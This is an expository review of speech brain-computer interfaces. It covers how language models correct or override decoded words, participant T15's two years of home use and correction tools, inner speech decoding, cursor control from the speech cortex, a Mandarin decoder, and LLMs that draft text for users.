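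The user's reaction to a mistake may provide a further check. In *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex*, Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in this area responded to errors in the displayed text while people used a speech BCI. A decoder could identify these errors from the neurons' activity with up to 86% accuracy, and the activity differed between errors of sound and errors of meaning. Such a signal could reveal even a fluent error, because it depends on what the user meant rather than on how probable the sentence is.

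An accuracy of 86% would still produce many false alarms in a system that is usually right. If that accuracy applied equally to right and wrong outputs, and one output in 20 was wrong, only about a quarter of the warnings would be correct. The signal also comes after the user has seen the mistake. It may therefore be more useful for opening the correction screen than for changing the text automatically.

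## Trials and home use by people who have lost speech

Whether these remedies are worth the effort depends on how often a decoder makes mistakes in everyday use, when users choose their own words. Replays of prompted sentences cannot measure that error rate or how users adapt to errors.

Live use gives weaker evidence about the language model itself, because each trial has only one or a few participants and researchers rarely switch the model off for comparison. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (2025) reports one such comparison, in Mandarin. The neural decoder alone got 61.5% of characters right. Adding a three-gram model raised this to 73.1% but slowed output from 56.7 to 49.7 characters per minute. The sentence test took place on a single day, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap (50.0–73.1% and 61.5–80.8%). The system used the sound of the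 participant's voice to detect when speech began, so the result may not carry over to someone who has lost speech.

### Earlier trials and their language models

T12 was the first person to use a speech BCI with a large vocabulary. Willett and colleagues tested her decoder on five days when she tried to speak aloud and on three days when she silently mouthed the words, which she found less tiring. The live system used a trigram model and no LLM. She reached 62 words per minute, more than three times the previous record for any BCI, which was 18 words per minute with a handwriting decoder.

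Metzger and colleagues reported their results with Ann in the same year. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, lists her system as faster than T12's, but its vocabulary was much smaller.

T15's system added an LLM, OPT, to live decoding. After each sentence, OPT rescored the n-gram model's candidates. T15 began using the 125,000-word vocabulary on his second day with the system. Card and colleagues found that the word error rate fell to 2.7% within 16 hours of use.

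| Participant | Language model used live | Vocabulary | WER, prompted sentences | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T12, 2023 | Trigram | 125,000 | 23.8% | 62 |
| Ann, 2023 | N-gram | 1,024 | 25.5% | 78 |
| T15, first large-vocabulary test | N-gram and OPT | 125,000 | 9.8% | – |
| T15, following months | N-gram and OPT | 125,000 | 2.5% | About 32 |

The table does not show how much the LLM helped, because T12 and T15 also differ in electrode count and speaking speed. T15's improvement from 9.8% to 2.5% probably came mostly from more training recordings.

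### What vocabulary size shows about the language constraint

T12's tests with two vocabularies show more clearly how much the language side of the system contributes to accuracy. When she vocalized, her word error rate was 9.1% with the 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with the larger one, although the neural decoder did no better with the small vocabulary. When she spoke silently, the phoneme error rate was slightly higher with the small vocabulary (22.1% against 20.9%), but the word error rate was less than half as high (11.2% against 24.7%).

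A short word list corrects errors because it leaves out most of the words that sound alike. If the list contains "nurse" but not "purse", and the decoder mistakes the N for a P, the closest match is still "nurse". In a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the same mistake produces "purse", and the language model has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between the two words.

Choosing one of 50 equally likely words takes $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits of information, while choosing one of 125,000 takes about 16.9 bits. The short list therefore requires up to 11 fewer bits per word. The actual difference is smaller because some words are much more common than others, and the trigram model already uses this.

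The low error rate does not measure the effect of words missing from the list, such as "purse", because every test sentence uses only words on it.

The decoder built by Willett and colleagues seems to depend a good deal on a language model for its good performance. They argue that it does not depend too heavily on one, since the network often produced sensible phoneme sequences by itself. But the phoneme error rate was 19.7%, which would leave only about 37% of words without a mistake if phoneme errors are independent and a word has 4.5 phonemes. The live system got 76% of words right, so the vocabulary and the trigram model must have corrected many of the others.

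### T15's record at home

Card and colleagues followed T15's use of the system for nearly two years after his operation. For the first nine months, a researcher had to be present, which limited him to a few sessions a week. From day 281, his care partners could connect the equipment themselves, which takes about 20 minutes. He used the BCI on 364 of the next 397 days, and his average daily use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours.

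He used the system for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, or nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words per minute. At that rate, he was speaking for about 580 hours, or 15% of the time the system was on. His alternatives were much slower, at 6.8 words per minute through expert interpreters and 6.3 when typing with a head-controlled mouse.

T15 has since identified himself publicly as Casey Harrell. Harrell and Card describe his typical day in *Living life through a brain-computer interface*. It starts with about five minutes of calibration and continues with messages and video meetings. Before he had the decoder, someone had to translate for him in a nearly silent room, and he could not keep up with a conversation. Now he reads to his daughter and helps with problems at school. The account does not show how much the language model contributes, but it does show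 that the system as a whole is accurate enough for him to choose it over his other options.

At home, only T15 knows what he meant to say, so the researchers asked him to rate each sentence. They told him to be strict and not to accept "cat" for "cats".

| T15's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

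The study's headline figure, that 92% of sentences were at least mostly correct, is the sum of the first three rows. T15 told Card and colleagues, when asked, that he counted a sentence as "mostly correct" if at least two thirds of its words were right. A ten-word sentence with three errors could therefore qualify. He added that in most such sentences of more than ten words, 85–95% of the words were right.

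He rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, and it reads fluently. He gave the same rating to "very decision because you will see so many jokes", which is clearly garbled. Some mistakes therefore remain visible in the language model's output.

### Why free use is less accurate than prompted tests

T15's newest decoder got 99.2% of words right on prompted sentences, but only 53.3% of sentences were right at first. Part of this gap comes from counting whole sentences instead of words. If errors are independent, a decoder with 99.2% word accuracy would get a sentence of 10.7 words, his average at home, fully right about 92% of the time.

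His way of speaking explains more of the gap. He came to prefer silent speech at home, and in prompted tests of silent speech, word accuracy was 96.5%. At that accuracy, the same calculation gives 68% of sentences fully correct, which leaves about 15 percentage points still to explain.

His ratings also allow a rough estimate of the word error rate at home. The estimate assumes that a tenth of the words were wrong in sentences he rated mostly correct and half in those he rated incorrect. Adding the words he changed when editing gives an error rate of about 8% before corrections, compared with 3.5% for silent speech in prompted tests. The result depends heavily on the assumption about incorrect sentences.

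It is unclear why silent speech is harder to decode. In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, Card and colleagues suggest that T15 moves his mouth more strongly and precisely when he tries to make sound, which could produce a clearer signal. When they compared 1,857 attempts with sound and 1,008 silent ones, one electrode array responded more strongly to the attempts with sound, another to the silent ones, and the other two gave mixed results. A general loss of signal strength therefore does not fully explain the difficulty.

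Home conversations also differ in content from prompted tests. T15 told Card and colleagues that the decoder does worse on sentences of about three words or fewer, and much better when it has more context. He also thinks that most of the completely incorrect sentences come from his "obsession" with getting the exact right word. Someone who keeps trying to say a difficult word at home can produce repeated failures, whereas a prompted test counts that word only once.

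We would also expect this from a strong language prior. A short sentence gives the language model little context to make an unusual word more likely, so repeating the word by itself may be less effective than using it in a longer sentence. T15's comments do not prove that the language model caused these failures, since the neural decoder may have had too few examples of the same words.

Long sentences provide more context but also more chances for an error, and T15 often ran several sentences together before stopping. The longest utterance the system decoded without an error had 215 words.

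The topic of conversation also affected accuracy. On day 361, the researchers began giving the language model T15's recently decoded sentences to help it choose the candidate that best fitted the conversation. This could help with a name that has already come up, but it could also make an earlier decoding error more likely to recur, or favour the old topic when he changes the subject. Card and colleagues list the change but do not report accuracy with and without it.

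### Fatigue and false sentences during sleep

Fatigue affects both the person and the recorded signal. According to the *Peer Review File*, while T15 was asleep the system sometimes detected speech and produced nonsense "sentences". The researchers classed an output as coming from a tired or sleeping user when the eye tracker had found no gaze for at least two minutes. They counted 3,714 such outputs, compared with 139,364 sentences when he was alert, and found at least five on 37% of days.

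Running T15's decoder while he sleeps is like testing other decoders on noise, except that the input occurs naturally. The decoder's search can return only dictionary words, so a reader may not be able to tell from the text alone that he never tried to speak.

To study tiredness, the researchers needed to measure decoding quality without knowing the intended words. They compared the phonemes from the neural decoder with those in the final text. A large difference means that the language model changed much of the decoder's output. On one example day, the difference tended to be larger when the neural signal had less power, which was also when T15 seemed less alert. The language model apparently determined more of the final text when the brain signal was weaker.

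Of the measurements in the home-use study, this difference comes closest to showing the language model's influence. It cannot be used to count overrides, because it increases both when the language model repairs a phoneme error and when it replaces a correct phoneme.

### How far to trust the ratings

T15 had good reason to rate sentences accurately, because the researchers used his ratings to select training data. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button for fewer than 1% of sentences. He switched ratings off three or four times a week, for instance when his chair was too far from the eye tracker or when he needed to speak quickly in an emergency. The researchers had no independent way to check his judgements.

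The ratings also make it less likely that a decoder will learn the language model's mistakes when it is retrained automatically. Card and colleagues trained new versions of the network on prompted sentences and on sentences from home use that T15 had confirmed as correct. A fluent error would enter the training set only if he missed it or pressed the wrong button. But this selection favours words that the system already decodes well, so the rare words it often misses may remain underrepresented.

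Accuracy improved over the two years, but the researchers changed the system too often to link most of the improvement to one cause. The clearest clue comes from around day 600, when they replaced the recurrent network with a transformer and kept the same language models. T15 noticed that the new system got more sentences fully correct and more hard words right. This suggests that better decoding of his brain signals helped with words the old system had got wrong, although his impression is not a controlled comparison.

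### Correcting the text

With early versions of his interface, T15 had to repeat the whole sentence if any word was wrong, which proved impractical. Peracha and colleagues worked with him to develop three correction screens. The language models that support these screens, including OPT-6.7b, all run on local computers.

The first version of the screen offered complete alternative sentences. The second added single-word suggestions on a separate screen. The third combined both kinds of suggestion and let the user add, delete or type words. The word suggestions come from ModernBERT, a language model that can predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it.

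| Correction screen | Average time spent correcting | Sentences he marked fully correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences only | 19 seconds | 40% |
| Sentences and words on separate screens | 34 seconds | 41% |
| Both together, with more editing tools | 62 seconds | 59% |

Peracha and colleagues conclude that T15 found the extra time spent editing worthwhile when he wanted accurate text. That time is considerable, since he could say almost 60 more words in 62 seconds. In conversation, he can leave a sentence as "mostly correct" if the listener will understand it, and save the editing for a report or an email.

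The new screen may not be the only cause of the rise from 41% to 59%. The updated design arrived on day 616, two weeks after the new neural decoder, which probably left fewer errors in each sentence. T15 also told Card and colleagues that he had started checking every sentence with one mistake after they explained how important this was. His own estimate of how often he could make a sentence completely correct was lower, at 30–40%.

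T15 made 91.2% of successful corrections by editing word by word and only 8.8% by choosing another whole sentence. Choosing a sentence took 18 seconds, compared with 46 for word-by-word editing, but T15 mostly did this with shorter sentences. The first correction screen showed only the five most likely candidates. Cinà found the true sentence on 89% of T15's lists, but this was for prompted sentences. Those lists also held up to 100 candidates, so the true sentence could be on the list but rank too low to appear on the first correction screen.

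The suggested words may also leave out an unusual word that the decoder's language model rejected, because ModernBERT chooses words that suit the surrounding text. Typing avoids this problem. T15 marked 76% of sentences fully correct when he typed a replacement, compared with 65% when he used the other editing options. He may have typed mainly when he cared most about the result, so the difference does not prove that typing works better.

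T15 fully corrected 23,566 sentences, and according to the *Peer Review File*, he changed an average of 1.33 words in each. The errors in these sentences were not typical, because he usually skipped sentences that had gone badly wrong.

The corrected sentences could help to show how often the language model overrides the user's brain signal, which live trials have not established. For each sentence, the researchers have the brain recording, the system's first output and the words T15 says he meant. They could decode the recordings again without the language model and count for how many of the 31,557 changed words the neural evidence had favoured the correction. They have not reported such a count, and other teams cannot make one because the home recordings are private.

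### Decoding inner speech

Attempting to speak is tiring for many people with paralysis, so researchers have also tried decoding inner speech, in which a person imagines saying words without trying to move. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, including T12, T15 and T16. T16 is a woman who has limited speech after a stroke.

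Inner speech produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. In a test with seven words, a simple classifier identified T12's attempted words 97.9% of the time and her imagined words 72.6% of the time. Guessing would have been right 14.3% of the time.

Three participants then imagined whole sentences while the system decoded them live. The researchers trained the decoders on up to an hour of inner speech and on earlier recordings of attempted speech. All three decoders used an n-gram model, and the decoder for participant T15 also used OPT to rescore the candidates.

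| Vocabulary | Participants | WER |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | T15 | 14% |
| 50 words | T12 | 24% |
| 50 words | T16 | 33% |
| 125,000 words | T15 and T16, three sessions | 26–54% |

The large-vocabulary results are imprecise because each session tested only 15 to 29 sentences. For the session with the highest error rate, the 95% confidence interval is 42.5% to 65.3%. The tests with the two vocabularies took place months apart and used different training data, so they isolate the effect of vocabulary size less well than T12's attempted-speech tests do. They still show that accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary is weak evidence of how well a person could express an unrestricted thought.

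A weaker signal also gives the language model more influence over the decoded words. Kunz and colleagues limited this influence when they tested whether a decoder could pick up inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. T15 and T16 counted coloured shapes on a screen, without instructions to count in words. An ordinary language model might turn weak evidence into "one, two, three" because those words often occur together, so the researchers used a model that contained only numbers and ignored the preceding word. The decoded numbers still tended to rise during each trial, which is good evidence that the counting came from the brain signal.

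The researchers also asked participants to think freely, for example about a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the text was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish the phrases, because they could not tell whether the phrases matched the participants' thoughts. Because the decoder contains a model of plausible English, a plausible phrase is weak evidence of what a person was thinking.

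Even so, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance, so a BCI might sometimes display words that the user meant to keep private. One safeguard is to train the network to treat inner speech as silence. In offline tests, this largely prevented unwanted output without making attempted speech harder to decode. For systems that use inner speech deliberately, the researchers tested a keyword that the user imagines saying to unlock the decoder. In live tests with T12, the system detected with 98.75% accuracy whether she had imagined the keyword.

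## Text, voice, cursor and devices from one implant

T12's imagined keyword was a command rather than text for someone to read. The same implanted electrodes can be used to produce text or a synthetic voice, animate a face, or move a mouse cursor or robotic arm. A language model can help directly only when the output is words.

An LLM inside the decoder helps determine which words the user attempted. A separate LLM can then answer the decoded text, draft a reply or carry out an instruction. A mistake by the first LLM gives the user the wrong words, but the second can produce the wrong reply or action even when the words are right.

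### A cursor from the speech area

T15's electrodes are in his speech motor cortex, but he also uses them to move a mouse cursor. Card and colleagues run three decoders in parallel on his signals. One produces text, one turns imagined movements of his right hand into cursor movement, and one clicks when he imagines squeezing his fist. T15 later stopped thinking about his hand and relied on what he calls "intuition".

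The cursor and click decoders use no language model. The cursor decoder was a linear formula until day 654, when a small recurrent network replaced it. Every 10 milliseconds, the network takes in 256 numbers and outputs a direction and speed. The click decoder is still linear. T15 can adjust the cursor speed and click sensitivity himself, but Card and colleagues describe no setting that lets him change the weight given to the language model.

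In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how well T15 could select a highlighted tile in a grid of 196. Using the linear decoder, he averaged 2.90 bits per second, equivalent to one correct selection every 2.6 seconds. Three earlier participants with electrodes in the hand area of the motor cortex had reached 1.4, 2.2 and 4.16 bits per second. The later network mainly sped up calibration, cutting the average time T15 needed to gain control each day from 2.0 minutes to 0.8.

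Cursor decoding depended heavily on the position of the electrodes. In a replay of the recordings, a decoder that used only one of the four arrays misjudged the intended direction by an average of 40 degrees, compared with 39 degrees for all four. One of the two best arrays for speech was almost useless for the cursor, with an error of 88 degrees when guessing would give 90. An implant placed purely for speech might therefore miss the cursor signal.

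Speaking also slows cursor control. When T15 had to say a word while moving the cursor, his median time to reach a target rose from 3.51 to 4.51 seconds. In daily life he can avoid this by alternating between speaking and pointing.

### Pasting speech into other programs

A small program on T15's own computer receives his cursor movements and clicks, and can paste his decoded sentences into any text field. To search Wikipedia, for example, he says the search term, clicks on the search box and pastes the words. He can use email, text messages and web pages in the same way, without special versions of those programs. After Card and colleagues added cursor control on day 358, he used it for an average of two hours a day.

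The language model improves the pasted text but isn't used to find or click the search box. It also helps little with email addresses and passwords, which don't follow the patterns of ordinary sentences. T15 can enter these by saying individual letters or using an on-screen keyboard.

He still uses eye tracking for most of the BCI's own menus, including the button that turns on the neural cursor. Tests with two tile sizes suggest why he uses both methods.

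| Grid | Neural cursor | Eye tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 36 large tiles | 1.67 bits per second | 2.59 bits per second |
| 196 small tiles | 2.90 bits per second | 0.80 bits per second |

Gaze worked well for large targets such as menu buttons, but poorly for small ones such as web page links. The neural cursor's score on the large tiles came from early tests, before the researchers improved its settings, so its disadvantage there may be smaller than it looks.

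The eye-tracking software pulls the gaze point towards the centre of nearby buttons. This is a kind of prior, because it assumes a user who looks near a button probably wants to select it. Priors can therefore help with pointing too, but this one comes from the screen layout, not language.

### Text, voice and a face from one grid

In *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues (2023) produced three outputs from the 253 electrodes on the surface of Ann's brain. Only the text output used a language model.

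The text decoder used a five-word n-gram model at a language weight of 4.5. Its neural network alone got 29.4% of the sounds wrong. Adding the 1,024-word vocabulary and the language model reduced this to 18.5%. Metzger and colleagues conclude that the network contributed most to the accuracy, which is a fair reading, although the vocabulary and language model still removed more than a third of the errors. The n-gram model also had an advantage it would not have in conversation, because the researchers built it from the full collection of sentences from which they drew the test sentences, so its training text included the correct answers.

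For the voice, a second network chose among 100 short units of sound, and a speech synthesiser turned these into audio. Neither step used a dictionary or a language model. Listeners who transcribed the audio got 8.2% of words wrong when Ann was limited to 50 set phrases. For general sentences they got 54.4% wrong, compared with the text decoder's error rate of 25.5%.

The difference of about 29 points does not measure the language model's contribution, because the two tests used different sentences and the voice network was trained on about 6,300 sentences while the text network was trained on about 9,000. The listeners also used their knowledge of English to interpret unclear sounds, so a language prior affected the voice test too.

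T15's everyday voice reads out the final text, so it includes both the language model's corrections and its overrides.

In live use, animation software calculated the movements of Ann's animated face from the decoded sound, so the face carried no further information from the brain. In offline tests, a separate network decoded the movements directly from her brain signals. People who watched the silent animations and chose between two possible sentences were right 74.3% of the time for general sentences, compared with 50% for guessing.

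The researchers also decoded facial expressions unrelated to speech. A classifier distinguished strong attempts to look happy, sad or surprised with a median accuracy of 96.9%. A language model could not have helped in this test, because there were no words to provide context.

### Speaking and gesturing at the same time

People often speak and gesture together, which is difficult for separate decoders that share electrodes. Brosler, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, studied this problem in two people with surface grids. One decoder chose among up to ten phrases and another among up to ten gestures, which a full-body avatar then performed.

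At first, the researchers trained each decoder on its own task and on periods of rest. The decoders often responded when a participant was doing only the other task, with median false-alarm rates of 30.6% for one participant and 76.0% for the other. After the researchers added recordings of the other task to the training data, labelled as rest, the median rate fell to zero for both participants.

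Decoders trained only on separate speech and gestures also missed many attempts to do both at once, classifying 14.5% of them as rest in one participant and 34.9% in the other. Training on both separate and combined attempts lowered these rates to 1.0% and 4.5%.

In a live test of combined attempts, the decoder correctly identified 70.0% of phrases and 66.0% of gestures for the participant with ALS, compared with about 9% by chance. The decoder chose only among whole phrases, so a language model had no word sequences to rank, and the improvements came from better training data. Brosler and colleagues suggest that similar training could reduce interference in penetrating arrays such as T15's.

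### Why Mandarin leaves less to correct with

In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, Qian and colleagues used one speech decoder to produce sentences, control a robotic arm and an avatar, and converse with an LLM. The participant was being monitored for epilepsy and could still speak. In the sentence test, a trigram language model raised accuracy from 61.5% to 73.1%, but output was slower, so the number of correct characters per minute rose only from about 35 to 36.

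The test favoured the trigram language model because the participant read the same five sentences six times and the researchers had trained the model on the study's sentences. The percentages are consistent with 26 characters, of which the system typically got 16 right without the language model and 19 with it. One might expect a larger gain from a model that had already seen the sentences.

The structure of Mandarin may partly explain why the gain was not larger. Each character is one syllable, and its tone, or pitch pattern, is part of the word. Mandarin has about 1,300 combinations of syllable and tone for 3,500 common characters. The syllable *jiā*, for instance, can stand for more than 20 characters, including those for "home", "plus" and "good". Even when the neural decoder gets the syllable and tone right, the system still has to choose the character.

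Errors are also harder to detect in Mandarin than in English. If an English decoder gets the last sound of "kitchen" wrong, the result might be "kitchem", which is not a word, so the decoder can use its dictionary to recover "kitchen". If a Mandarin decoder gets the tone of *jiā* wrong, the result might be *jià*, which can mean "price". Since *jià* is also a valid word, the language model can detect the mistake only from the surrounding characters.

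For this reason, Qian and colleagues decode whole syllables instead of phonemes. In tests on single characters, their network identified 71.2% of syllables from a set of 394, and a second network identified 69.1% of tones. They did not compare this with a phoneme decoder, so they have not shown that syllables work better. Many Mandarin words also have two or more characters, which gives a language model some context. A model that looks further back than two characters might correct more errors than theirs did.

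### Short commands

Commands give a language model even less context. With the robotic arm, the system got 78.3% of characters right but only 54.0% of whole commands. Each command had one to three characters, all of which had to be correct. If errors are independent, 78.3% accuracy per character gives 61% for a two-character command and 48% for a three-character one. The measured 54.0% is close to the expected result if the other characters in a command did little to help correct each one.

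Commands are often too short for later words to help correct an earlier one, and the alternatives may be equally plausible. For example, "left" and "right" both make sense after "move", so the decoder cannot use a language prior to determine which one the user meant.

Choosing commands that sound different may help more than a better language model. Metzger and colleagues tested a classifier on the 26 code words of the NATO alphabet, such as "alpha" and "bravo", which are easy to tell apart. It identified 96.8% of Ann's silent attempts over 19 sessions, without retraining or sentence context. A device could also wait for the user's confirmation before acting. Confirmation matters more for a robotic arm than for text, because the user can delete a wrong word but may not be able to undo a movement.

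### LLMs that receive the decoded text

The Mandarin system got 76.9% of characters right when the participant spoke through the avatar and 65.4% when she talked to an LLM. Decoding still relied on the trigram model, not the LLM. Qian and colleagues do not report how often the LLM's replies fitted what she had meant to ask.

A chatbot can often work out the meaning of a garbled request, much as an LLM inside a decoder corrects text, but it does so without the neural scores. If the chatbot asks "Did you mean ice cream?", the user at least has a chance to answer.

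An LLM can also write on the user's behalf. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* describes Bradford Smith, who has ALS and types with a Neuralink implant. He uses the chatbot Grok to draft replies on the social network X. This can save him a lot of typing, but the article reports *MIT Technology Review*'s concern that drafting this way makes it harder to distinguish what Smith wants to say from what Grok suggests.

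*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* raises the same question of "who said what" about language models inside decoders. A language model that overrides the decoder replaces words the user tried to say, whereas one that drafts text adds words the user never attempted but can accept or reject. Counting drafted words in a BCI's words per minute would therefore overstate how fast it decodes.

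*Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (2025) discusses LLM agents that act on decoded brain states, such as a tutor that tracks a student's engagement through brain signals. Such an agent may act without any sentence from the user, so there is no text to check beforehand.

### Where the added functions come from

None of the added functions in these systems depends on an LLM inside the decoder. For each function, the table lists what makes it possible and what a language model adds.

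| Function | What makes it possible | What a language model adds |
|---|---|---|
| T15's cursor and click | Position of one array; two small decoders | Nothing |
| T15's email and web use | Cursor, eye tracking and the pasting program | More accurate text |
| T15's everyday voice | Text-to-speech | More accurate text, including any overrides |
| Ann's voice and face | Networks that decode sounds and movements | Nothing |
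| Speech with gestures | Broad electrode coverage; training on both tasks | Nothing |
| Robotic arm in Mandarin | Syllable and tone decoders | Probably little, because commands are short |
| Drafted replies | Any reliable way of entering text | The wording itself, from an LLM outside the decoder |

The language model inside the decoder matters more as more functions depend on its text. When T15 only read his words on a screen, an override affected one sentence that he could see. If he pastes that sentence into an email or has it read aloud, the email or speech will contain the same error.
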